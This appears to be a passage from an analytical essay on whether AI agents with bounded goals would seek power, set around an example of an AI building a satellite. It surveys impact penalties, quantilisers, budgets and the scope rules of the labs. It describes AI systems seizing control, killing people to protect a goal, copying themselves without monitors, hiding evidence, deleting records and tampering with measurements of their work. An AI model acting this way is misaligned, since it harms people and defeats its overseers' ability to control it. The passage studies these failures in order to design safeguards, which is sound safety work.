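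But seizing power wouldn't conflict with any of this AI's goals. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because robbery would violate his other values, whereas the AI could seize power and still keep tidy accounts. The content of the AI's other goals therefore matters more than their number. An AI with only two goals, to build the satellite and to obey its operators, could be safer than an AI with a thousand goals that didn't include obedience or anyone's welfare.

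Many kinds of work don't seem to require an AI that seeks power, though another reply to Amodei is that an AI without any such tendency wouldn't be capable enough for the work people want from it. A programming agent could in theory make its software more likely to exist by taking over the world, but it can do an excellent job by writing the code. Ordinary engineering is also enough to build a satellite. The critics may be right that if one developer builds a restrained AI, another could build a more powerful one without the restraint, but that is a reason to worry about the second developer's AI.

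Amodei does expect serious risks, and he thinks a more moderate form of power-seeking could be one of them. He also describes stranger possibilities. An AI might decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, conclude that it is in a video game it can win only by eliminating the other players, or develop a paranoid or violent personality during training. Such an AI could turn to weapons during an ordinary satellite project even if no war threatened the launch, so a spare satellite or a second ground station wouldn't prevent that.

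## Can the goal be written so that outside threats stop mattering?

A designer might be able to write the satellite AI's goal so that weapons are never worth acquiring. Some proposals penalize the AI for using resources or changing the world, and others have it aim for less than the best possible result. None of these would keep the AI from noticing a nuclear threat, but they could change how it responds.

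### The lamp on the street corner

From 2011 to 2013 Alexander Kruel, who wrote under the name XiXiDu, interviewed researchers about risks from AI. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists his questions, including how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In the comments on the first interview, readers of the forum LessWrong argued about an AI with the small job of keeping one street corner lit.

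One reader said that a narrow goal doesn't imply limited influence. An AI that tries to keep light at a constant level might treat the Sun as an obstacle because it rises and sets. Another reader, speaking as an engineer, answered that a sensible specification would allow a broad range of brightness. That might lead to street lamps that also provide shade, but not to a lamp that tries to destroy the Sun.

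A critic replied that humanity would be doomed even with the band. In the critic's story, people are the most pressing threat to the goal because they might remove the lamp or close the road, and they use energy that the AI will need for lighting later. The AI kills everyone within a week. It then takes control of the rest of the universe, which contains dangers, such as asteroids, and resources, and keeps the corner lit at the lower end of the band for a trillion years.

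The engineer thought this story assumed very careless designers, and proposed a score of the form

F(light at the detectors) − G(resources used)

F is flat across the best part of the band and falls smoothly on either side. It allows for detectors that break or get covered. It counts light for only five years, because the owners expect to review the system then. G rises faster and faster as the AI uses more resources, and could rise sharply once that use is far above any reasonable level.

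This AI would still think about asteroids. It would also resist early removal, which the engineer thought was more likely to be hostile than authorised. But thinking about threats uses resources too, so the AI would stop considering a threat once it no longer expected to find a countermeasure worth the resources. It would reject even a plan that was certain to work if the plan used more resources than the light it saved was worth.

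Suppose, with invented numbers, that five years of light are worth 1,000 points and that using x units of resources carries a penalty of x²/100 points. The penalty is 1 point for 10 units and 100 points for 100 units. Above about 316 units, the penalty exceeds the value of all the light, so no threat, however likely, could justify using that much. The ceiling on F matters as much as the slope of G, because without it the AI could justify using any amount of resources, as it could for the digits of pi.

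Another reader compared this with wanting to eat something tasty every day. Becoming dictator of the Earth would improve the odds, but there are much easier ways to get a tasty meal. The reader admitted that some minds might find it far easier to take over the world, or might badly underestimate the difficulty.

### What counts as a resource?

One reader had thought of a resource budget before and found no flaw in it, except perhaps that "resources" was undefined. The engineer replied that people who fear AI already assume it can measure the energy available to it, but accepted that the AI would have to price resources correctly and that the prices might be open to tampering.

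A more inventive objection was that the AI might try to make G as small as possible. It could make itself more intelligent, earn a fortune on the stock market and buy a generator so that its own thinking costs nothing. It could then take over the world to protect the generators on its lamps. If a monitor inside the AI measures the cost, the AI could instead build a copy of itself without the monitor.

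The engineer answered that G covers everything directed towards the goal, wherever it came from. Spending money from the stock market lowers the AI's score just as spending the owners' money does. This definition is hard to express in terms a machine can use, but the engineer thought any AI able to plan such schemes must already understand causes well enough to apply it. The objector found this plausible, provided the AI also counted what its copies used, including a copy that ignored how much it used and hid its work from the original.

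Most of the argument depends on that condition. An AI can understand what its owners mean by "resources" and still follow the formula it was built with. Even a perfect version of G measures only what the AI uses, not the harm it does. For example, if the council decides to remove the lamp, the AI might be able to delete the work order from the council's computer for less than a cent.

A penalty on resource use therefore blocks the claim about acquiring weapons or control only where acquiring them would take a lot of resources. The other three claims still hold, because an AI with this goal would still notice threats, allow for them, and use resources on any protection whose benefit outweighed the penalty, as it did when it hardened the satellite. The designer also has to count resource use over a longer period than benefits. If G stopped after five years along with F, the AI could take out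 a loan due in the sixth year without being penalized for the repayment.

### Why can a bounded task still grow?

The flat band and the five-year limit make lighting the corner look like a bounded task. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses a Disney cartoon to show how such a task can still grow. Mickey Mouse tells a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps pouring until it floods the workshop.

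Suppose Mickey sets a deadline of 1 pm, and the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by then and 0 otherwise. The score concerns one cauldron and one afternoon, and it can't rise above 1. The broomstick will still flood the workshop if it maximises its expected score. Its camera or memory might be faulty, so it can never be certain that the cauldron is full enough, and another bucket always makes success slightly more likely.

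The satellite AI has the same reason to keep checking its work as the AI with the 32 paperclips. If success is worth 100 units, a round of checks that raises its chance from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent adds 0.09 units, so a maximiser that values only the satellite will run them. Outside threats become more important as the work improves. Once the chance of a fault in the satellite falls below one in 100,000, a war with a one in 10,000 chance is the largest danger left.

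Arbital's remedy is to let the broomstick accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. It can then carry out such a plan and stop, because more effort no longer counts as better. But plans that flood the workshop or destroy the world after 1 pm also pass. Arbital adds that every part of the program would need similar limits, since a component that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible would itself be a maximiser. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, points out that a satisficer might also rewrite itself as a maximiser, because a maximiser would meet the threshold too.

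A minimum acceptable chance of success can become dangerous when the outside threat is serious. Suppose a 10 per cent chance of war lowers the best ordinary plan's chance of success from 97 per cent to about 87 per cent, and only controlling a government would raise the chance above 95 per cent again. An AI that accepts nothing under 95 per cent then has to take control or give up. The designer could tell it to stop and ask the company whenever ordinary plans fall short, but would then have to define which plans count as ordinary.

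A task with a deadline gives the AI no reason to plan for a war after the deadline, or to protect itself against one. Before the deadline, a maximiser has as much reason to guard against war as it would with no deadline, while a satisficer may ignore a small risk.

Bounded tasks have other advantages. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* notes that an AI with a limited job can ask its users questions and doesn't need to be as powerful as possible, so designers could limit its abilities to what the job requires. Arbital's *Limited AGI* warns that this is harder than it sounds, because designers would have to counter the pull toward greater ability at almost every point in the AI's work. They also can't simply give the AI a strong module for cars and a weak one for planes, for much the same reason that an AI trained to drive red cars could drive blue ones.

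### A price on changing the world

Deleting the council's work order uses almost no resources, but it changes what happens on the street. A designer could penalize such changes. Yudkowsky's test case is an AI asked to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and to do only that. It should not paint everything else in case some of it counts as a car, and it should stop after the last car. The hope is that a big change is easier to define than a bad one, so that an AI could avoid bad changes by avoiding big ones.

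Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write such a goal as

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R is the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. Under the proposal, u should have a ceiling that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. R should have no ceiling, so that success in the task can never outweigh an enormous impact.

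Armstrong and Levinstein measure impact by comparing the world where the AI is on with one where a chance fault kept it off. These worlds always differ in countless details. An AI might make breakfast for an unpredictable voter who then decides a close election, but nobody could have foreseen this, so it shouldn't count as a high impact. They therefore compare how likely various futures are, as judged in advance. One method takes millions or billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI would have trouble gaining great power without affecting some of them.

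In another version, R depends on how much evidence an observer decades later would need to tell that the AI had been on. In the version with billions of facts, R is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. This limits the penalty, so μ has to be large enough to compensate.

### How heavy should the penalty be?

Choosing μ is difficult. Suppose success is worth 1, an ordinary launch has an impact of 0.1, and a plan with weapons has an impact of 0.5. Doing nothing scores 0. The table shows which values of μ lead the AI to choose the ordinary launch, for three invented levels of threat.

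| Ordinary plan succeeds | Plan with weapons succeeds | Values of μ that lead to the ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.1% | 0.0025 to 9.5 |
| 20% | 95% | 1.875 to 2 |
| 10% | 95% | None |

With a mild threat, almost any reasonable value of μ works. As the threat grows, the range of safe values shrinks and then disappears. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large μ and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the AI might do nothing for a million steps and become dangerous at the next one. In the last row of the table, the AI does nothing until μ falls below 1.9, and then it arms itself.

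For tasks that could have succeeded without the AI, they suggest a better comparison, in which the designer compares the AI's world only with worlds where the task succeeded by luck. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. A random choice would have picked the best stock one time in a thousand, and the AI's advice should leave the world looking as it would have after that lucky choice. For the satellite, the comparison would be a world in which a human team launched one that worked. The launch itself then adds almost nothing to R, but weapons still increase it.

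If this lowers the two impacts in the table to 0 and 0.4, any μ above about 2.1 leads to the ordinary plan in all three rows. The designer can then just set μ high. Armstrong and Levinstein add that success without the AI must not be too unlikely, because otherwise the comparison would be with a very strange world.

An impact penalty also discourages an AI from removing an outside threat by harmless means. If the satellite AI talked two governments out of a nuclear war, the world would differ enormously from the one without the AI, so the penalty would be large. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a similar problem with an asteroid heading for Earth. A low-impact AI wouldn't help to deflect it, because saving the Earth is a large impact.

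One proposed solution uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid. Each calculates one of the two coordinates. Alice's goal covers only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact, and she gives it. Bob's goal likewise covers only worlds in which Alice is off, so he gives his correct coordinate too. Because both are actually on, the laser hits the asteroid.

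This fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein want such an AI to learn a general concept of low impact from the worlds its goal covers and apply it to the real one. But the concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also fits those worlds, and they know of no easy way to rule out concepts like that.

### Loopholes in the penalty

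Under the penalty, the AI can still notice a threat and plan for it. Quiet precautions, such as keeping a second copy of the design files, add little to R. The penalty is aimed at the last of the four claims, about weapons and control, but a clever AI might find ways around it. Yudkowsky lists several, such as freezing everything so that nothing changes, or altering people's brains so that they don't notice their cars are pink. An AI that loses points for leaving evidence also has a reason to hide that evidence.

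Armstrong and Levinstein raise other problems. The AI calculates R using its own probability estimates, so it might change how it makes those estimates. Many low-impact AIs could also have a large impact together, although making each one indifferent to the others might prevent this.

Yudkowsky also objects that a low-impact AI would still try as hard as possible to push its impact towards zero. He would prefer "mild optimization", in which the AI does the job reasonably well, keeps its side effects reasonably small and then stops. In 2016 he considered this an open problem, partly because the AI must not build another system that tries harder.

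The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that impact needed its own definition. He wanted people to reject plans with huge side effects so that the AI could learn what they objected to. In the discussion under Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a cautious, low-impact AI would be much easier to build than one that decides for itself what is good in the long term. Christiano replied that an AI doesn't need to predict people perfectly to know that they won't order their own deaths. Yudkowsky feared that a powerful search would find a plan that people would approve by mistake and that would then kill them.

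Christiano's point seems strong in the satellite case, because an AI doesn't need a subtle model of the company to predict that the company would refuse to buy missiles. Yudkowsky's worry applies more to a plan whose danger the company can't see.

### A price on gaining power

Turner, whose theorems about keeping options open came up earlier, and his colleagues also developed a penalty called attainable utility preservation. It measures changes in what the AI could achieve, rather than changes in the world as a whole. In situation s, the AI's reward for taking action a becomes

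reward(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

The designer picks n side goals unrelated to the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the AI could achieve side goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is how well it could achieve that goal after doing nothing. The sum adds up these differences, and λ sets how heavily they count.

Suppose buying missiles would improve the AI's prospects for three side goals by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.4, the average of the three. Ordering solar cells would improve each by 0.01, so the penalty is only 0.01. The penalty also applies to lost ability, so the AI has a reason not to break things it might have used. Turner and colleagues tested the method in simple simulated worlds, where it reduced side effects.

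Compared with a general impact penalty, this more directly blocks an AI from acquiring new means, and it barely restricts thinking or ordinary precautions. But critics argue that an AI might get around it by building a second system and leaving the power with that one, much as the lamp's AI might build a copy that ignores costs. It might also kill everyone quietly, if doing so barely changed how well it could achieve the side goals.

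### Choosing among plans that people trust

Penalties require the designer to find a measure that a clever AI can't get around. Jessica Taylor's quantilisers start instead from plans that people already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of her work, gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and isn't scored on whether it causes a crash. Because the score leaves out something people care about, the plan with the highest score may be terrible.

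A quantiliser takes a trusted distribution of plans, such as those that human engineers might draw up, and ranks them by score. It then picks at random from the best fraction q. If P(a) is the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution, the quantiliser picks it with probability

Q(a) = P(a)/q if a is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise

When several plans tie at the cut-off, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) both divide the remaining probability among them in proportion to P.

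No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Suppose one trusted plan in a billion involves weapons, and q is 1 per cent. The chance that the AI picks such a plan is then at most one in ten million, even if weapons would give the satellite the best score. Over a thousand such choices, the chance that any of them involves weapons is at most one in ten thousand. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find only bad ones.

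The quantiliser can still choose ordinary protection. If one trusted plan in 200 hardens the satellite against nuclear explosions, and those plans have the best scores, the quantiliser picks one of them half the time, far more often than engineers do. It would still almost never seek weapons. That seems close to what the company would want.

The choice of q is a compromise. If q is too large, the AI may choose a mediocre plan. If q is one in a billion, the limit on weapons in the example rises to 100 per cent and gives no protection. At 1 per cent, the AI does about as well as the best hundredth of human plans, which is probably enough for a satellite but may not be enough to cure cancer.

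*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. If the plans came from arms manufacturers and one in a hundred involved weapons, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent might always choose weapons. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* assumes that the score accounts for the mistakes people often make, though it may leave out other kinds of failure. A trusted distribution of peacetime plans might also be a poor guide in a nuclear crisis.

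*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the theorems about power to other ways of making decisions, including quantilisers. This doesn't refute the limit of one in ten million, because the danger depends on how likely each kind of plan is to come up, as in Wentworth's argument about plans to cure cancer. A quantiliser whose P follows what engineers do would rarely gain power.

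One critic considers the design a dead end because an AI can come into conflict with people without maximising anything. An AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips may expect people to shut it down and decide to get rid of them first. This is a fair objection to relying on a limited goal, but it is weaker against a quantiliser, which can choose such a plan only if the trusted distribution includes it, and then only rarely.

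It is unclear whether anyone could build a quantilizer. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses the wider family of methods that make an AI optimise less strongly. These methods rely on the idea that an AI has to search harder to find a way of cheating on its score than to find the behaviour its designers want. But the paper says they are unlikely to be worth using, because they restrict all of the AI's planning, including the useful part.

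### Aiming for a target and no higher

A satisficer with a threshold of 95 per cent can still aim for 99.999 per cent. In the simplest design from SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximise, the agent must instead make its expected score equal to a target, called an aspiration. If a working satellite scores 1 and a failure scores 0, a target of 0.95 means a 95 per cent chance of success.

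The agent can meet a target whenever it lies between the lowest and the highest expected scores that any plan could achieve. The proof uses a mixture of the two extremes. The agent follows the plan with the highest score with probability

p = (target − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

and otherwise follows the plan with the lowest. This gives the right average, but it could be disastrous. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has to restore the average temperature of the Earth to its level before industry. It might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

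The project's own method looks for moderate actions instead. At each step the agent picks either a single action that can meet the target or two actions, one that would fall short and one that would exceed it. If it picks two, it chooses between them at random, with odds that meet the target on average. It then passes an adjusted target to the next step. In SatisfIA's example, the agent is shopping for apples, which come in packs of three, and can buy one pack or two. Walking always gets it to the market, while public transport gets it there two times in three. If the target is an average of four apples, the agent could take public transport and buy two packs if it arrives, or it could walk and buy two packs one time in three and one pack otherwise.

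Several plans usually meet a target, so the designer can add criteria for choosing between them, such as how much each plan changes the world. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several measures at once, so a satellite project could have separate targets for reliability and spending.

An AI with an aspiration has no reason to pursue the last fraction of a per cent. If its target is a 95 per cent chance of success, weapons that raise the chance to 95.1 per cent would make it miss that target. But it could combine weapons with a less reliable satellite and hit 95 per cent exactly, so the extra criteria have to exclude that plan. A serious threat causes the same problem as it does for a satisficer, because the AI may need control over others to get back up to its target. A target range, which SatisfIA also considers,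 would allow for small threats but not large ones.

The proofs assume that the agent predicts the results of its actions correctly. SatisfIA also calls for programmers to write the decision procedure themselves, instead of letting it emerge from training. That rules out an agent that is one large neural network, so the design can't be applied directly to a language model.

### Rewarding only the near future

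Developers of language models can't write F minus G into a model and be sure that this is its goal, but they can choose which results they reward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* finds more promise in training only on results within a set time than in making an AI optimise less in general. In this "myopic" training, developers never adjust the model because of anything that happens later. The model therefore has no incentive to learn elaborate schemes whose benefits come only after that time, and its performance on shorter tasks needn't get worse.

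*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who combined short-sighted training with feedback on whether an overseer approved of each step. Their language model agents avoided cheating that took several steps to set up, including in a programming task where the agent wrote tests for its own code. Cheating in small tasks is very different from acquiring weapons, but the mechanism is relevant. Training the satellite AI this way would never reward it for missiles turning out to be useful three years after it bought them. It could still learn to buy them if an overseer approved the purchase at the time.

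The overseers would also have to supply most of the foresight. A second ground station might save the satellite in a war five years from now, but the AI would get credit for suggesting one only if somebody saw its value that day.

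## What do resource limits and permissions prevent?

The company that orders the satellite probably can't rewrite the AI's goal or change how developers trained it. But it can limit how much money the AI may spend, which computers it may log in to and which decisions it must leave to a member of staff. These limits aren't part of the goal, so a maximiser whose only goal is the satellite has no reason of its own to favour them.

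Resource limits and permissions can restrict an AI in three ways. It may lack the means to do something. Without access to the company's bank account, for example, it can't use the company's money to buy missiles, whatever its goal is. It may have the means but not the permission, as when it can email any firm but its instructions tell it to deal only with approved suppliers. Or it may need approval from a person, such as a finance director who signs every large contract. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* discusses how people could have prevented a mistake by an AI agent. The company that deployed the agent could have required explicit approval before it acted, and the user could have refused to let it make purchases at all.

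Withholding the means is the most dependable of these limits because it works whatever the AI's motives are. But the means a job requires usually have other uses. An email account for ordering solar cells also lets the AI write to a minister. A prohibition depends on the AI obeying it, or on a separate program that checks each action. Approval depends on a person who understands the request and has time to read it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, warns that people who have to confirm every trivial action may get used to confirming everything.

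The satellite AI needs broad abilities, but not necessarily broad freedom to act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as something designers can set separately from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

### The task as a constrained problem

In mathematical terms, the AI has to choose the plan a that

maximises P(success | a), subject to cost(a) ≤ B and a ∈ A

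Here B is the budget and A is the set of plans that use only permitted actions. A plan that needs approval is added to A once somebody approves it. The budget doesn't penalise spending within the limit, whereas a resource cost in the goal would penalise every dollar spent. A maximiser will therefore spend the whole budget if the last dollar makes success even slightly more likely.

The shadow price of a limit is the gain from loosening it by one unit. If S(B) is the highest chance of success possible with a budget of B, the shadow price of the budget is S(B + 1) − S(B). The table uses invented figures, in which a budget of $200 million leaves a 5 per cent chance of failure and every further $10 million halves that chance.

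| Budget | Highest chance of success | Gain from another $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 95% | 0.33 percentage points |
| $210 million | 97.5% | 0.17 |
| $220 million | 98.75% | 0.08 |
| $250 million | 99.84% | 0.01 |

The shadow price falls quickly but never reaches zero. B is fixed in the formula, but somebody in a company can change the budget, so a positive shadow price gives a maximiser a reason to want it raised. The AI could ask the finance director for more money. That would be harmless and often useful, since the company may not know that another $10 million would halve the risk of failure. But the AI would gain just as much by getting the money without asking.

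People disagree about whether an AI would try to get around its limits. In one online discussion, a commenter argued that an agent naturally fights a constraint because it stops the agent from doing what it wants. Another replied that words like "want" don't obviously apply to an AI, and that a constraint just rules out some possible solutions. Each description fits a different design. If the AI's planning program searches only plans within the budget, it never evaluates a plan to get a larger budget, even though one would help. If the AI compares every plan it can think of and only the bank enforces the budget, plans to get more money are among those it compares.

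A prohibition also has a shadow price, which is how much the AI would gain if the action were permitted. In the earlier comparison of hardening, a spare satellite and weapons, the AI would gain nothing from lifting a ban on weapons in six of the eight cases, because it wouldn't choose them anyway. The ban makes a difference only in the two cases with free resources and almost no risk that anyone stops the AI, where lifting it would gain the AI 0.09 units in the 8-year task and 10.4 units in the 1,000-year task.

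A company that fears drastic measures has a reason to be generous in permitting harmless alternatives, because they reduce what the AI would gain if the ban on weapons were lifted. If the AI with the 8-year task could only harden the satellite, it would gain 0.29 units from lifting the ban. If it could also buy a spare, it would gain only 0.09.

The company could also ask for the cheapest plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. As long as an ordinary plan met that standard, the AI would have no reason to buy missiles or seek a larger budget. But it would now gain from a lower standard. If the figures in the table continue in the same way below $200 million, a standard of 94 per cent would save about $2.6 million. The company would then have to worry less about weapons and more about the AI cutting back on tests.

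### A specification for the satellite

The table gives a specification the company might write, again with invented figures. The last column shows which of the four claims about outside threats (notice, allow for, protect and acquire) each line affects.

| Line | Instruction | Claims affected |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Spend at most $220 million in total, including any money raised along the way. | Protect, acquire |
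| Suppliers | Buy only satellite parts, launch services and insurance, and only from firms on the approved list. | Protect, acquire |
| Deadline | Hand over a working satellite by 30 June 2029, then stop. | Allow for, protect, acquire |
| Hazards to design for | Natural radiation, launch vibration, space debris and the loss of one ground station. | Allow for, protect |
| Acceptable chance of failure | At most 5 per cent over eight years from the hazards on the list. Once the design meets this standard, stop improving it. | Allow for, protect, acquire |
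| Approval | Ask before signing a contract above $1 million, opening an account or contacting a government. | Protect, acquire |
| Hazards not on the list | If one could add more than half a percentage point to the chance of failure, report it, take no measures against it and stop any work that depends on the answer. | Allow for, protect, acquire |

None of these lines prevents the AI from noticing a threat, and the last one depends on the AI noticing, because an AI that never thought about nuclear war couldn't report it.

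The budget line covers total spending because the AI could otherwise spend whatever it earned. It still doesn't limit anything that has no price. In another online discussion, about an AI told to get a hamburger for at most $10, a commenter would accept either a hamburger or a message that the AI can't find one at that price. The commenter also asked what a free hamburger costs if the AI gets it by publicly asking the restaurant for a coupon. Similarly, a favour from a minister might cost the satellite project no money. The approval line covers that case because the AI has to ask before it contacts a government.

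The approval line tells the AI to ask rather than avoid governments altogether, because the project needs a launch licence. Absolute prohibitions can easily rule out the task itself. For example, someone suggested telling an AI not to affect anything outside a certain volume of space, but another reader pointed out that the AI affects anyone who sees the result of its work, or even sees that it did nothing.

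The AI's work ends at the deadline, but the satellite has to last eight years, so a war in 2033 could still matter to its design. But the AI gains nothing by keeping itself running or holding on to money until then.

The standard for failure affects how hard the AI tries. On the figures above, the design meets that standard at $200 million, so the AI should leave the other $20 million unspent. Without the instruction to stop, a maximiser would spend that too. The instruction works only if the AI treats the standard as part of its task. A maximiser that treats the standard as one more limit would gain if it were removed, just as it would gain from a larger budget.

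Suppose the AI now works out that a nuclear explosion in space has just under a 0.8 per cent chance of ending the mission within eight years. Nuclear war isn't on the list, and the chance is above half a percentage point, so the AI reports it. It might add that hardening would cost $6 million. Then it stops work on the circuits that hardening would change and carries on with the rest. The company might accept the risk, pay for hardening or ask its customers. Satellite engineers ordinarily work in much the same way.

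If the AI reported 30 hazards one at a time and waited two days for each answer, the project would lose 60 days. The half-point threshold is meant to keep the list short. The AI could apply it dishonestly or describe a hazard in a way that favours the answer it wants, so an engineer who doesn't depend on the AI's figures should check its reports.

### What do OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models?

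According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added similar rules for AI agents on 12 September 2025, basing them on how a consultant works under a scope of work agreed with a client. A system's scope is everything its operators have authorised it to do for a task.

In the 27 October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, the scope defines which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. A written scope could list the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. Every scope must include a time at which the model stops acting until somebody confirms a new scope. In an example about a business trip to London, the model asks the user to confirm a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before it books anything. OpenAI's release notes for the two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, mention no change to the rules on scope.

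The model must stay within its scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. If a broader scope would substantially improve the results, the model should ask for one. So the satellite AI should tell the company when relaxing a limit would greatly improve its results.

OpenAI also forbids models to pursue aims of their own, such as self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, data and credentials. These overlap with the goals on Bostrom's list. But a model may consider them when this is "strictly instrumental to following the chain of command", meaning OpenAI's order of priority among instructions from itself, developers and users. That exception covers much of the behaviour that instrumental convergence describes, since an AI could argue, for example, that extra money is strictly instrumental to building the satellite.

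The rules on scope prohibit high-risk activities, including acquiring resources, hacking, deception and creating further agents, unless the model's instructions explicitly authorise them. Any agents the model delegates work to must keep to the same scope and obey the same orders to stop. The satellite AI could therefore raise extra money only if the company had authorised it.

Within its scope, a model should keep side effects small and in proportion to the task, and prefer actions that are easy to reverse. OpenAI counts gaining wider access to systems or data as a side effect, along with spending money and deleting files. Before an irreversible step, the model might back up its work or do a trial run. These rules would apply to a satellite project even if the specification didn't mention them.

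A written rule is evidence of what a developer wants, but it doesn't show whether agents keep to their scope in practice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". Training can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

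Anthropic puts more weight on judgement. Its *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its general-purpose models to behave, though some specialised models don't fully fit the document. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that models need to apply broad principles to new situations because specific rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic accepts that specific rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps absolute rules, called hard constraints, for some especially high-stakes behaviour.

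The satellite project can use both good judgement and fixed rules. Good judgement is more useful when the AI finds a hazard that nobody listed. A fixed rule is better for a purchase of missiles, because the company can know the answer in advance and test whether the AI gives it.

### Is a list of limits ever long enough?

A common argument about AI risk, known as the "evil genie" or "King Midas" problem, can make limits seem hopeless. Someone proposes a goal for a powerful AI, such as making paperclips. A critic describes how the AI could obey the exact words and still destroy humanity. The first person adds a restriction, the critic thinks of another disaster, and after a few rounds they give up.

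One sceptic says that giving up on restrictions tacitly assumes that the chance of a successful takeover stays high however many are added. But each restriction may leave only plans that are harder to carry out. Suppose an AI needs ability level X to take over the world, and a higher level Y to do so within its limits. Developers could add limits until Y is far above X. Since less capable systems are easier to build, the first highly capable ones would probably fall short of Y. The sceptic compares this to a marathon, which someone who trained could probably finish, but not in under two hours with broken legs.

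Under the sceptic's own proposal, the AI may make at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, and must not cause anyone's death or greatly shorten the lives of any group. Each limit helps where another is weak. For example, the deadline rules out a slow plan to control everyone on Earth, and a hurried one would almost certainly kill somebody, which the proposal also forbids.

A list of prohibitions can never be complete, but the company can list what it permits instead. The supplier line in the specification permits only satellite parts, launch services and insurance, so it rules out missiles without mentioning them. A limit on total spending likewise covers purchases that nobody thought of. The difficulty is then in wording the permissions precisely, since "negotiate with suppliers" could mean anything from a polite email to a threat.

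A stronger reply is that limits often share a weakness because the same people thought of them. One commenter compared them to the defences of medieval France. An invader using methods the French had never imagined might get past the archers, cavalry and walls for the same reason. If one limit has a 50 per cent chance of failing, adding a second that differs only superficially doesn't necessarily reduce the risk to 25 per cent.

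This can be written as a formula. Let c be the chance that an AI trying to get past its limits has a method that defeats all of them at once. Otherwise, suppose each of n limits fails independently with probability p. The chance that they all fail is

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

With c at 10 per cent and p at 50 per cent, the result is 55 per cent for one limit, 32.5 per cent for two and 10.1 per cent for ten. Adding more limits never brings it below 10 per cent. If c is 0.1 per cent, ten limits bring it to about 0.2 per cent.

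The sceptic therefore assumes, without saying so, that c is high. It might be for a superintelligence that could outwit everyone. The sceptic answers that developers build their AI systems and can restrict them from the inside, whereas the French didn't build the army that invaded them. The company can also try to lower c by using limits that depend on different things, such as the bank's computers, the AI's training and the finance director's judgement. These would share fewer weaknesses than ten instructions in the same document.

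Even limits that sometimes fail can change what a maximiser chooses. By the earlier formula, an attempt to take control isn't worthwhile once it is as likely to end the project as other people are, even if the attempt takes no time or resources. If other people have a 2 per cent chance of stopping the project, limits that would defeat 2 per cent of attempts are enough, provided that a failed attempt ends the project and the AI estimates the risk correctly. If that chance is 60 per cent, the limits may have to defeat 60 per cent of attempts. Such limits would hardly deter an AI whose goal is to compute digits of pi.

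Strict limits can also make an AI less useful. An AI that considers only the next minute can't plan a satellite project. The sceptic replies that even very loose limits help. A cap of a trillion paperclips would hardly affect a manufacturer, but the sceptic estimates that it would cut what the AI could gain from a takeover by about 50 orders of magnitude. A satellite company could also divide the project into shorter jobs, each with its own scope and end date. An AI that spends six weeks buying solar cells doesn't need to plan for a war in five years, but somebody else would have to do that and coordinate the jobs.

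One alignment researcher thinks that deliberately keeping AI systems to narrow, short-term goals could delay the worst dangers considerably, though not indefinitely. The researcher worries about what an AI will learn if developers discover that it tampered with their measurements of its work weeks earlier, and train it not to do so again. It may learn to stop tampering, but it may instead learn to avoid only the tampering they would eventually discover, which requires it to think much further ahead than its job does.

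Another participant in that discussion expected businesses to take such problems seriously because tampering would cost them money, much as a dishonest employee or shoddy accounts would. This expectation is plausible for a satellite company, which loses its own satellite if the AI fakes a test result. It is weaker for harm to other people, which the company has less reason to look for.

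## What do AI agents do in tests when something threatens their task?

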